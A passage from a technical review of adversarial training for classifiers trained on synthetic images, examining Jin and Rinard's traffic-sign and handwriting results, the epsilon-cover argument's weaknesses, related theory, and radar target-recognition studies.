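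Erdemir and colleagues tried several ways of choosing Ω. One bases each input's limit on how strongly that input correlates with the label, and another on its Shapley value, a measure of its contribution to the classifier's output. Both give more important inputs larger limits. A third uses expert knowledge to restrict the perturbation to inputs that a real attacker could change. They tested these choices on detecting malware, credit risk and spam, adjusting ε so that the average perturbation had about the same L2 size each time. Every non-uniform choice gave better protection against realistic attacks than a uniform limit.

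Their remaining option seems the most relevant to rendered images. It derives Ω from the covariance of the data, which measures how inputs vary together, and allows larger changes in combinations of inputs that vary a lot. If two neighbouring pixels vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, an L2 version of this limit lets them move in the same direction more than four times as far as in opposite directions. A shadow darkens neighbouring pixels together, so the limit would allow larger shadow-like changes and smaller speckle-like ones. For most perturbation sizes in the malware tests, the covariance of harmless programs gave the results closest to those of the expert's restriction. Whether it would work as well for images is an open question.

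These methods place the larger limit differently partly because they have different aims. Zhang and colleagues want to resist an attacker while losing as little accuracy as possible, and Erdemir and colleagues want to reproduce the changes that attackers really make. For rendered images, the comparable aim would be to reproduce the renderer's errors. A tight limit on the object doesn't always suit that aim, since shadows and dirt fall on signs as well as on their surroundings. The tight limit helps keep the label correct, but it prevents the perturbation from reproducing many of these effects.

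### Choosing a size without real photographs

Developers normally choose a setting such as ε by trying several values and comparing accuracy on a separate validation set. Using real images for that set would defeat the purpose of training without them. Developers can't use accuracy on the perturbed training images instead, because smaller perturbations make those images easier, so the comparison would nearly always select the smallest value.

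Looking at the perturbed images is a simple way to find an upper limit on ε, but not the best value below it. If a person can no longer read some of the signs, ε is too large for the object. A developer could also render the same sign with and without a shadow or sensor noise, and measure how much the pixel values change. The noise might well change them by only a few intensity steps, but most shadows would change them by more.

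Images from a better renderer could also replace real photographs for testing. For example, a developer could train classifiers on flat drawings with several pairs of perturbation limits for the object and background, then compare their accuracy on Sielemann and colleagues' more realistic renders. This would test the effect of shadows, blur and noise, but the renders contain too little occlusion to test its effect properly.

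Any such comparison should include a stronger search than the one used in training, because accuracy on unperturbed images can look respectable even when training has failed to produce robustness. In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, MultiGrad, a competing fast method, was trained with a limit of 16/255 and reached 74.9% accuracy on unperturbed images but 0% against a ten-step PGD search.

Jin and Rinard compared training with and without perturbations, but they did not compare different perturbation sizes in training, either for the whole image or for each region. They did vary the size of background attacks when testing finished classifiers, and radar researchers have varied the size of training perturbations under an L2 limit. Jin and Rinard's traffic-sign and character experiments differ in their perturbation limits, step sizes and the way they combine objects with backgrounds, so comparing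 the two doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice.

It is also unclear whether real images influenced the choice of final classifiers. According to the 2021 paper, Jin and Rinard checked each classifier every five epochs and reported the version that performed best on the training set. According to the README in charlesjin's repository, the reported version is the one that performed best on the test set, and accuracy at the final epoch is typically a few percentage points lower. Both sources give 95.9% for traffic signs and 90.2% for digits, so one of the two descriptions is probably mistaken. If the README is right, labelled real images were used to choose among 60 versions of each classifier. A developer without such images could not make that choice and should expect an accuracy closer to the final-epoch figure.

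## The theoretical argument and where it breaks

*Learning From Context-Agnostic Synthetic Data* justifies the perturbation step by an assumption about distance. Jin and Rinard assume that the renderable images form an epsilon-cover of the real ones. This means that for every real image, the renderer could produce one that differs from it by less than ε at every pixel value. They do not spell out how accuracy on real images follows, but the argument needs three premises:

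1. Every real image lies within ε of some renderable image, in the L-infinity norm.
2. The two images have the same correct label.
3. The classifier gives the correct label of every renderable image to everything within ε of that image.

These premises imply that the classifier is correct on every real image. Every photograph is close to a renderable image (premise 1), the classifier gives the photograph that image's label (premise 3), and this label is correct (premise 2). The inference is valid, and if the first two premises hold for only 90% of photographs, the classifier is still right on at least 90%.

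### Distance from a photograph to the nearest renderable image

The background causes little trouble for premise 1. Jin and Rinard place no restrictions on it, so in principle their renderer can put a sign in front of any scene, including the one in the photograph. The covering then has to hold only for the sign's pixels. But this requires a much stronger premise 3, because the classifier has to classify the sign correctly against every possible background.

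Premise 1 fails by a wide margin on the sign itself. The 2020 version of the paper lists partial shadows among the effects the perturbation should capture. A shadow that darkens a pixel from 200 to 100 changes it by 25 times the 4/255 limit.

That comparison is slightly unfair because the relevant distance is to the nearest renderable image, and the random transformations can reduce it. If the shadow dims the whole sign evenly, the random exposure change and colour jitter can reproduce it without any perturbation. But if the edge of the shadow crosses the sign, a white area has the value 200 on one side and 100 on the other, while the renderer gives the whole area one brightness. The best compromise is 150, which is wrong by 50 steps on both sides, or 12.5 times the perturbation limit of 4/255. Under that limit the two sides can differ by at most 8 steps, so the perturbation can reproduce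 only a shadow faint enough to darken 200 to 192.

Occlusion is worse. Suppose a leaf changes 5% of the values in a 32 by 32 colour image by half the pixel range. The largest change is then about 32 times the limit of 4/255. Large changes to a few pixels count for less under the L2 norm, but the leaf's change is still too large. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 0.87, while the leaf's change gives about 6.2.

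Even ordinary camera noise can violate the premise, because a single value outside the limit is enough. If a photograph differed from a render only by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps, about 140 of its 3,072 values would differ by more than the 4-step limit. With a standard deviation of 1 step, about 18% of photographs would still have at least one such value.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, make the general objection that perturbations with a bounded norm cannot represent natural changes such as lighting, weather and blur. In one of their examples, images of a traffic sign in sunshine and in a snowstorm differ greatly at most pixels, yet a driver reads the same sign.

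If the covering were the whole explanation, a perturbation of 4/255 should help with almost no photographs. In their ablation experiments, Jin and Rinard found a substantial gain on traffic signs, so something else must account for most of that gain.

### Why a larger limit does not rescue the argument

Raising ε makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but it soon makes premise 3 impossible. Suppose two renderable images have different labels and differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the classifier would have to give it both labels. Premise 3 can therefore hold only if ε is less than half the smallest distance between renderable images of different classes.

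To cover the leaf, ε would have to be half the pixel range. A uniform mid-grey image lies within that distance of every possible image, so the classifier would have to assign it to all 43 classes. Much smaller values of ε can also cause this conflict. In the dimmest training images, a "30" and an "80" sign in the same position differ by at most about 10/255, so premise 3 fails once ε reaches 5/255. Blur can reduce the difference further, so even 4/255 may be too large for a few very dim images.

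Premise 2 usually holds when ε is 4/255, since a change that small seldom alters what a legible sign shows. It becomes doubtful once ε is large enough to cover occlusion. If leaves hide the left side of the 8 on an "80" sign, the nearest renderable image may be a "30" sign. A classifier that satisfied premise 3 perfectly would then misclassify the photograph.

### Low average loss and correctness everywhere

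Premise 3 concerns every image the program can render and every point in that image's neighbourhood. Training gives only a low average loss on the images the program did render, at the points PGD found. Jin and Rinard's 1.3 million training images are a small sample from a continuous range of positions, distortions and colours, combined with any background.

A low average loss can also hide errors. Whenever a classifier chooses the wrong class, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.01, up to 1.4% of the neighbourhoods may contain an error. This figure assumes that PGD finds the true maximum. When it doesn't, the measured loss is too low and the real share of errors may be higher.

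We also cannot assume that only 1.4% of photographs would be affected. The average weights images by how often the program makes them, and photographs may mostly resemble images it rarely makes. For example, a sign in fog has low contrast, but few of the random settings produce a sign that pale. In the extreme case, all the photographs could lie in the neighbourhoods where the classifier fails.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

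The one formal result in Jin and Rinard's paper that bounds the classifier's loss, Theorem 3.1, concerns backgrounds. It applies to a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier whose output lies between −1 and 1. For each object o, let ō be the classifier's expected output over all backgrounds. The loss for an output a and a target b is 1 − ab, which is the hinge loss on this range. The theorem relates three quantities:

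- R, the risk, is the average loss when the target is the correct label.
- K, the average background bias, is the average loss when the target is ō, the classifier's own expected output for that object.
- α is an upper limit on the distance between ō and the correct label for any object. The theorem assumes that α is less than 1, so the expected output has the correct sign for every object.

Under these conditions,

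$$\frac{K}{2} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{K}{2-\alpha}$$

The proof starts with a single object, whose average loss is 1 − |ō| against the correct label and 1 − ō², or (1 − |ō|)(1 + |ō|), against the classifier's own expected output. The first loss is therefore the second divided by 1 + |ō|, which lies between 2 − α and 2 because |ō| lies between 1 − α and 1. Averaging over objects gives the theorem.

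Suppose every object's expected output has magnitude 0.8 and the correct sign. If the classifier outputs only +1 or −1, it is right on 90% of backgrounds. Then R = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, K = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and α = 0.2. The lower bound is 0.36/2 = 0.18 and the upper bound is 0.36/1.8 = 0.2, which equals R.

Reducing background bias therefore reduces the risk, which supports training on backgrounds that mislead the classifier. The condition on α is essential because a classifier that is always wrong has no background bias, so K is 0, but R is 2, the highest possible value.

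The theorem does not cover the perturbation step, because all its averages are over unperturbed renderable images. Its formal setting also assumes that the renderer can produce every image the classifier will receive. This is premise 1 with ε = 0, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge that synthetic images do not satisfy it. Finally, the theorem bounds an average, so it does not close the gap in premise 3 unless the risk is exactly zero.

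### A flatter loss around each image

Adversarial training may help photographs that lie far outside the covered neighbourhoods. For a small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

where the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Lowering the worst-case loss thus tends to shrink the gradient, and with a smaller gradient, other changes to the image also affect the loss less.

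Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, describe the method as a way to make a network's output stable around each training image. They expected it to improve accuracy on new images if many of those images lie close to training images of the same class. That condition is a looser form of the covering assumption. Accuracy did improve on unaltered test data, which came from the same source as the training data.

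Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) provide evidence in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that gradients do shrink. They trained several networks on MNIST, then attacked them using a method that penalized moving an image. The distance the images moved differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. It was smallest for their own form of adversarial training, which indicates the smallest gradients near the test images. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits, so ordinary accuracy gave little sign of this difference.

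A linear classifier shows why flatness can matter for changes well beyond the perturbation limit. If all 3,072 weights have the same size w and mixed signs, the worst perturbation of 4/255 lowers the score by about 48w. The leaf changes about 154 values by 0.5 each, which typically shifts the score by about 6w if the changes have no systematic relation to the signs of the weights. A classifier trained to withstand the perturbation then has ample margin for the leaf, even though the leaf changes each of those values by 32 times the limit in premise 1.

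The same leaf would lower the score by 77w if all its changes worked against the classifier. Real cases should lie between 6w and 77w, since a leaf has a fairly uniform colour and neighbouring weights are often both positive or both negative. The margin is also smaller when the search alters only the sign. If the sign fills half the image, training would protect against a fall of only 24w.

If flatness is the main cause, penalizing the gradient directly should improve accuracy on photographs about as much as adversarial training does. The benefit should also fade for large changes to the image, because in a real network the gradient at the rendered image no longer predicts the loss after such changes.

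### Features that survive perturbation

Adversarial training may also help by changing which features the classifier learns. A network can lower its training loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people do not notice. Adversarial training makes these faint patterns useless if a perturbation within the limit can reverse them. Some of them come from the renderer and are absent from photographs, so a network that cannot use them should transfer better. The shape of a sign and the digits on it usually have enough contrast to remain useful under these perturbations.

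Salman and colleagues discuss a version of this hypothesis, in which training a network to ignore changes that people also ignore gives it features more like the ones people use. Their experiments give it some support. In the tests with frozen networks, adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy than ordinary ones on all 12 new tasks, although three of the differences were under a quarter of a percentage point. They also transferred better than networks trained on images with altered textures, which is another way to discourage reliance on fine patterns.

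If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training should hurt when classes differ only in faint details, because it removes those details along with the useless ones. The best training limit in these experiments did vary in this way: it was an L2 norm of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, and about a tenth as large for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was responsible, since enlarging a small picture spreads each detail over many pixels and makes it harder to erase. When they shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels before training, the other datasets behaved almost like the two CIFAR sets.

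If this explanation is right, the gain for traffic signs should extend to shadows and dirt that change the image by far more than ε, as long as the sign's shape remains visible. The trained classifier should also rely more on the sign than on its surroundings. The explanation does not predict the size of the gain. The evidence for it is indirect, since these experiments used no rendered images, and Salman and colleagues leave open why adversarially trained networks transfer better.

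### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the limit on each image with a limit on the whole collection. It looks for parameters that keep the average loss low under every probability distribution P close to the training distribution P₀:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving images. ρ is the budget. Sinha and colleagues typically use the squared L2 distance between images as the cost and set the cost to infinity if the label changes, which builds premise 2 into the definition. Some images may move a long way if most hardly move.

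This does relax premise 1, but a small budget still allows little occlusion. Changing every value by 4/255 moves an image about 0.76 in squared L2 distance, while the leaf moves it 38.4. If the average budget is 0.76, at most about 2% of images can have such a leaf.

Solving this problem exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty. For each training image xᵢ, the search maximizes

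$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, x_i, y_i) = \max_x \big\{ L(\theta, x, y_i) - \gamma\, c(x, x_i) \big\}$$

where c is the cost of moving the image and γ sets how heavily the cost counts. Training on the resulting images closely resembles PGD training. The method also gives a certificate. With high probability, the average loss under any distribution within the budget ρ is no more than γρ, plus the average of φ over the training images, plus an allowance for the finite sample.

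If the distribution of real photographs lies within that budget, the certificate limits the average loss on them, which is closer to what a developer wants than premise 3. But the certificate is hard to use here. A developer without photographs cannot measure their distance from the renders, and Sinha and colleagues warn that the allowance for sampling may be too large for practical use. An efficient search also requires a smooth loss and a large γ, which means small perturbations. Jin and Rinard's traffic-sign network does not meet the smoothness condition because it contains leaky ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, their method did worse against large perturbations than ordinary adversarial training did.

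*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) adapted the approach to larger changes by measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. Adding colour to a grey image changes many pixels but may barely change the features that identify the object. The method alternates between ordinary training and a search for images that raise the loss without moving far in feature space. It adds these images to the training set and starts later searches from the enlarged set, so an image can move a long way in several small stages.

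Volpi and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar sets of digits and better labelling of street scenes in other seasons and weather. Like domain randomization, their method is meant to widen the range of training images, but it needs no simulator. For small changes, the search is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared gradient with respect to the features, so it is also a form of flattening.

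Under this version, training should help most when real and rendered images of a sign produce similar features despite different pixels. That is plausible for an even change of lighting but less certain for a leaf covering part of the sign, because a network that has never seen occlusion may produce quite different features. Volpi and colleagues also had no way to know the right budget in advance, so they trained several classifiers with different values of γ and used the most confident one for each test image.

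### When synthetic training provably works

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, October 2026) examines what conditions would guarantee success on real images. It covers two-class problems and assumes that real and synthetic images follow the same labelling rule.

The first sufficient condition is overlap, meaning that no kind of image is more than M times as common among photographs as among synthetic images. With M = 10, a classifier that is wrong on 0.1% of synthetic images can be wrong on at most 1% of photographs. Odunlami and colleagues show that, under this condition, the usual guarantees for training on finite samples carry over to real images. Their bound on the excess error has a floor that depends on what the network can represent. The part above the floor shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the number of training images,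 so halving it takes about 16 times as many images.

The condition fails if photographs include something that the renderer never produces, such as a sign behind a leaf. A sufficiently flexible network can then be almost perfect on synthetic images and almost always wrong on photographs that the renderer could not have produced. No amount of synthetic data rules this out, and neither does a small Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and real distributions. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is consistent with this failure because it requires a low worst-case loss around the training images as well as a low loss on the images themselves.

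Odunlami and colleagues tested how far real and synthetic images overlap. They had a vision-language model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used four current image generators to produce 32,200 counterparts from the descriptions. A neural network distinguished real from synthetic images with almost perfect accuracy, even though many of the synthetic ones looked photorealistic. No detector could do this if the two distributions overlapped substantially. A flat drawing of a sign pasted onto a random background should be even easier to tell from a photograph.

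However, synthetic and real images can be close together without overlapping. If one pixel had an even value in every synthetic image and an odd value in every photograph, a detector could separate the two sets perfectly, even if that pixel differed by only one intensity level. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the overlap condition, but it does not test the epsilon-covering assumption.

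The paper's second sufficient condition is a sound relative of the covering argument. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and suppose that it changes by at most L_f per unit of L2 distance. Let f\* and L\* be the same quantities for the true labelling rule. Each synthetic image that the classifier gets right then has a safe radius of

$$r(x) = \min\left\{ \frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*} \right\}$$

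The classifier's answer cannot change within the first of these distances, and the correct label cannot change within the second. The classifier's error on photographs therefore exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the share of photographs that lie outside all the safe radii. The first ratio replaces premise 3, the second replaces premise 2, and premise 1 becomes a matter of how many photographs are close enough.

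Suppose the classifier is about 95% confident in its answer for a synthetic image, which corresponds to a score of 3. For the first ratio to be at least 6.2, the distance to the leaf, the score must change by no more than about 0.5 per unit of distance anywhere. For a change of 4/255 at every pixel, a limit of 3.4 would be enough. Adversarial training encourages small slopes near the training images but doesn't guarantee a limit everywhere. Forcing the slope down may also leave the network unable to separate similar classes, because its score can change only slowly.

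Odunlami and colleagues showed that the bad case is possible with real images by training a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on photographs. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, since nothing in the synthetic data favours wrong answers on photographs. When they trained 90 networks of varied design on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on them also tended to have lower error on real images. For the generator with the closest relationship, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. The overlap condition cannot explain this, so Odunlami and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of functions that neural networks tend to learn, but regard the reason as an open question. A developer could use such a relationship to rank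 classifiers without photographs, but would still need some labelled photographs to estimate their error rates.

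## Ablation experiments on traffic signs and handwritten characters

Jin and Rinard ran an ablation experiment, which adds or removes one component of a method, to measure how much the perturbation helps. They compared five versions of their training program on traffic signs, digits and handwritten characters. Adding the perturbation raised accuracy in every comparison, by 1 to 21 percentage points.

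### The three tests

In each test, all the training images come from one synthetic image per class, and none of the networks was pretrained on real images.

| Test | Synthetic originals | Test images | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 sign drawings | 12,630 photographs | five-layer convolutional network |
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 digits from a font | 10,000 handwritten digits | two-layer convolutional network |
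| Characters (Omniglot) | 20 font characters per run | 400 handwritten characters per run | ResNet18, with 18 layers |

In the "20-way" character test, the network classifies each image as one of 20 characters. For each run, Jin and Rinard picked 20 Omniglot characters at random, trained a new network on font versions of them, and tested it on 20 handwritten copies of each. Their ablation results for characters are averages over 10 runs.

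Only the traffic-sign test involves a camera. The other two go from printed to handwritten characters, where the shapes differ but nothing casts a shadow or hides part of the object. They show whether adversarial training helps with another kind of mismatch between training and test images, but provide little evidence about whether it helps when the training images lack shadows or leaves.

### Accuracy under the five conditions

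Jin and Rinard call the five conditions

- baseline, which is ordinary training on the randomly transformed drawings;
- random-context, which draws random backgrounds for the training images;
- refinement-only, which uses random backgrounds and perturbs each image by PGD;
- bias-correction, which reuses earlier training images as backgrounds but leaves out the perturbation;
- full, which combines the reused backgrounds with the perturbation.

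Accuracy on the real test images, in percent, was as follows:

| Test | Baseline | Random-context | Refinement-only | Bias-correction | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 72.0 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 95.9 |
| Digits | 81.9 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 90.2 |
| Characters | 71.9 | 69.8 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 92.2 |

Two pairs of columns isolate the perturbation. Refinement-only adds it to random backgrounds, and the full method adds it to reused ones:

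| Gain from the perturbation (percentage points) | Signs | Digits | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random backgrounds | 14.3 | 1.4 | 21.0 |
| With reused backgrounds | 8.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 |

On traffic signs, the perturbation removed 51% of the errors left with random backgrounds and 68% of those left with reused backgrounds, where the absolute gain was smaller because there were fewer errors to correct. The perturbation and background reuse therefore seem to correct largely different errors on signs, and the full method needs both, since neither alone exceeds 88%.

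On characters, the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It reaches 90.8% with random backgrounds, and reusing images adds only 1.4 points. One likely reason is that Omniglot characters have blank backgrounds, so a classifier gains little from learning to ignore clutter.

### How the choice of checkpoint affects the comparison

A network's accuracy on real images can rise and fall during training, so the reported figure depends on which checkpoint (saved version) the researchers select. For signs and digits, Jin and Rinard's paper says the checkpoint was selected by training-set performance, but the README in charlesjin's repository says it was selected by test-set performance and that accuracy at the final epoch is a few points lower.

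If the README is right, 95.9% is the highest of 60 measurements on the test photographs. The effect on the ablation is harder to judge. If the full method scored 3 points lower in its final epoch, at 92.9%, the perturbation would still add between 5.6 points (if bias-correction lost nothing) and 8.6 points (if it also lost 3). With random backgrounds, at least 11.3 of the 14.3 points would remain. A few points of selection bias could therefore exaggerate the gain on signs but would not account for all of it.

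The paper also mentions that longer training brought no significant improvement or degradation. Together with the README's remark, this suggests that accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints rather than steadily declining. If so, the accuracy of the best of the 60 checkpoints is partly due to luck.

The character results don't have this problem. Jin and Rinard don't describe choosing a checkpoint for them; they train each network for 150 epochs and then test it. With 10 runs per condition, gains of 21.0 and 11.7 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. These handwriting results are therefore the most reliable evidence that the perturbation helps. The evidence that it helps with photographs comes from the sign results, which are less carefully documented.

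### Why digits gain so little

Accuracy on MNIST was 1.0 and 1.4 points higher with the perturbation, or 100 and 140 more digits correct out of 10,000. These gains are smaller than the differences between checkpoints, which can be a few points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the perturbation helped with digits.

A network trained on real MNIST digits gets 99.2% right, according to results that Jin and Rinard collected from other papers. Every condition except the baseline ended up well below that, between 88% and 90%, perhaps because of a shared limitation that neither component addresses.

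The synthetic digits may vary too little in shape. People write a 4 with an open or a closed top, a 7 with or without a crossbar, and a 2 with or without a loop, but one font contains only one version of each. Rotating, slanting or blurring a closed 4 will not open it, and neither will a perturbation that changes each pixel's value by about 13 out of 255. Training on several fonts would be a simple test. If this explanation is correct, adding a second and third font should improve the results far more than the perturbation did.

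Omniglot also consists of handwriting, however, and its gains were the largest of all. The people who drew its characters copied them from examples on a screen, so their drawings probably follow the printed shapes more closely than everyday digits do. The networks also differ, as ResNet18 has far more capacity than a two-layer network to learn faint details of 20 font characters, and the perturbation makes those details unreliable.

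Random backgrounds may also have corrected some of the errors that the perturbation would otherwise have corrected. They raised accuracy over the baseline by 6.4 points on digits but only 0.1 on signs, and lowered it by 2.1 on characters. Refinement-only gains 7.8 points over the baseline on digits, but the ablation didn't test the perturbation without random backgrounds, so it's unclear how much of that gain the perturbation would achieve by itself.

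### Shadows, occlusion and random noise

*Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that GTSRB's photographs differ in lighting and include occluded signs, so the dataset is suitable for checking whether the perturbation makes up for missing occlusion and shading. But Jin and Rinard report only one accuracy for the whole test set. With reused backgrounds, the perturbation raised the number of correctly classified photographs by about 1,090 out of 12,630. That gain could come from signs behind branches or from evenly lit signs with slightly more grain than the drawings.

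Sorting the photographs would help to decide between the explanations for the method's success. A gain on partly shaded or occluded signs would be evidence against the covering argument and for the idea that the network learns to rely on high-contrast shapes. People could label a few hundred photographs by hand in a day, and running the released classifier on them would take minutes. The comparison would also require training a classifier without the perturbation, which anyone can do with the public code.

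The ablation also lacks a control with random noise. Adversarial perturbation makes the pixel values of the training images vary more, and it makes them vary in the direction that most increases the current loss. Only the second effect requires the gradient search, which takes extra computation. Training with random noise of up to 4/255 on the sign would separate the two effects, and radar researchers have made a comparison of this kind. Random noise did little to protect the MNIST classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues against attack, but camera grain is much closer to random noise than to an attack, so noise might do better on photographs. If it also raised accuracy from 72.1% to 86%, the eight gradient steps per image would be unnecessary.

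### Comparison with 100,000 synthetic signs and 31,367 photographs

Jin and Rinard compare their 95.9% with two results from Saito and colleagues' *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017). Training on SynSign alone gave 79.2%, and adding 31,367 unlabelled photographs of real signs raised this to 96.2%.

In asymmetric tri-training, two classifiers learn from the labelled synthetic images and then label the photographs. The method keeps a label only if both classifiers predict it and at least one does so with high confidence (above 90% in the traffic-sign experiment). A third classifier trains on the photographs with these labels, and the cycle repeats with more photographs each time. The approach needs many photographs from the place of deployment, whereas Jin and Rinard's method works without them.

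The comparison with SynSign suggests that difficult training images help more than realistic ones. With only 43 drawings, either the perturbation or the reused backgrounds alone beats the 79.2% accuracy from training on SynSign by at least 7 points. Part of the difference may come from the network, though. When Saito and colleagues added batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values, accuracy after training on SynSign fell from 79.2% to 75.7%. A fair test would be to train Jin and Rinard's network on SynSign, with and without the perturbation. That would also show whether adversarial training still helps when the synthetic images are already more varied.

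The figures of 95.9% and 96.2% were measured on different sets of photographs, so the 0.3-point difference is too small to rank the methods. Saito and colleagues followed a procedure that Ganin and colleagues had used for domain-adversarial training, which reached 88.7% on the same task. They picked 31,367 GTSRB photographs at random for adaptation and tested on the rest. *Domain Adaptation Meets Disentangled Representation Learning and Style Transfer* (2017) describes the same split, in which the 31,367 photographs come from GTSRB's official training set of 39,209, leaving 7,842 for testing. Jin and Rinard used the 12,630 photographs of the official test set.

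Both methods may have used labelled photographs. Saito and colleagues used 3,000 of them for validation, although Jin and Rinard's table lists only the unlabelled ones. Jin and Rinard may have used the labelled test set to choose a checkpoint.

On digits and characters, the full method roughly matches older methods that were trained on handwriting, although its own networks were not. Jin and Rinard report 90.2% on MNIST, against the 90.4% they list for CyCADA, a domain adaptation method trained on photographed house numbers and 60,000 unlabelled handwritten digits. On 20-way Omniglot, the full method scores 92.2%, while methods trained on other handwritten characters range from 92.0%, for an early Siamese network, to 99.6%.

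### Later results from synthetic signs

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the three tests. Repeating the sign and digit experiments should be fairly easy, since charlesjin's repository contains the drawings, the training scripts and trained classifiers for both.

The 95.9% is no longer the highest accuracy on GTSRB for a classifier trained on synthetic images. Sielemann and colleagues reached 98.3% with more realistic renders, which leaves less than half as many errors. *Synthetische Daten, die die Realität ersetzen können*, a short German summary by Sielemann, Wolf and colleagues, attributes the result to a 2024 conference paper. A second version of the images, from a faster renderer that doesn't trace the paths of light, gave 98.2%, so simulating light precisely contributed little here. Sielemann and colleagues think the realistic dirt and wear on the signs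 probably account for much of the improvement over the older CATERED dataset.

Their selection procedure is also cleaner because it did not use GTSRB. They tried three learning rates and kept the one that worked best on held-out images from the same synthetic dataset. But two other differences make it hard to attribute the result to the renders alone. The dirt and scratches in the renders are modelled on real worn signs, whereas Jin and Rinard's training images contain nothing from real signs. The classifier, ConvNeXt-Small, is also much larger and more modern than Jin and Rinard's five-layer network, and they do not state whether it was pretrained on photographs. 95.9% may still be the best published figure for training from one drawing per class with no real data.

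In *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*, Lopes da Silva and Fernandes (2022) evaluated synthetic training sets, alone and combined with real images, on German, Belgian and Croatian photographs. Jin and Rinard's sign results come only from German photographs, so it is unclear how well their settings would work for other cameras and roads.

Large pretrained models now make it possible to recognize signs without training on them. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe the sign in a photograph, searches for the most similar official designs, and has a language model choose among them. It identified 82.45% of signs in difficult road images, a figure not directly comparable to the 95.9% on GTSRB because the images came from elsewhere. Like Jin and Rinard's method, it needs only a reference design for each sign.

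Sielemann and colleagues did not use adversarial training, and nobody seems to have tried it on their renders. Training on the renders gives 98.3% on GTSRB and training on real photographs gives 99.9%, so adversarial training could close a gap of at most 1.6 points. By comparison, Jin and Rinard's baseline and full method differ by 23.9 points. Any improvement would be worth looking for on occluded signs, because the renders contain few of them.

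## Radar studies: training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

Jin and Rinard's results on traffic signs come from a single research group, and their ablation has no random-noise control. Radar researchers have tested adversarial training independently and compared it with noise. Their classifiers identify the vehicle in an image, a task called automatic target recognition. The researchers train them on simulated images because real images of a foreign tank from every side are expensive and often impossible to obtain.

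### How simulated radar images differ from measured ones

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. "Synthetic" refers to the antenna, so researchers call real radar images "measured". To simulate a radar image, a program takes a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle, assigns a material to each surface, and calculates how much of the pulse each part sends back. It then adds the ground and applies the radar's blur and noise. Much of the vehicle's signature consists of bright points, often where flat surfaces meet at right angles and reflect the pulse straight back to the radar. A small error in the computer model can therefore remove a bright point or create a false one. Simulators also simplify the reflections and usually treat the ground as a uniform rough surface. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) point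 out in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that speckle, the grain typical of radar images, is weaker in the simulated ground of one popular dataset than in measured ground.

Most of this research uses two public datasets, MSTAR and SAMPLE. MSTAR contains measured images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA collected in the 1990s. Its standard test set has 3,203 images of ten kinds of vehicle, seen from nearly every direction by a radar looking down at 15 degrees. SAMPLE, which the laboratory released in 2019, pairs measured images with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Its vehicles face only directions between 10 and 80 degrees. Researchers usually train on 806 of the simulated images and test on 539 measured ones.

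### Adversarial training and random noise on SAMPLE

In *Adversarial training on SAR images*, Lewis, Cai and Bullard (2020) made an early attempt to close the gap with adversarial training, but the gains on measured images were marginal. They added perturbed images to the original simulated ones, whereas Jin and Rinard train only on perturbed images. In *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, Majumder (2024) lists the 2020 study alongside work that uses adversarial training to protect radar classifiers against attacks and signal errors.

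A year later, *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) reported larger gains from classifiers trained on the 806 simulated SAMPLE images, with each setting run 100 times. Ordinary training gave about 50% accuracy on measured images. Adversarial training raised it by 21.5 percentage points on average, and Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel, raised it by just over 21. The difference is about two of the 539 test images. The best combination of techniques reached 91.87%, and ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, passed 95%.

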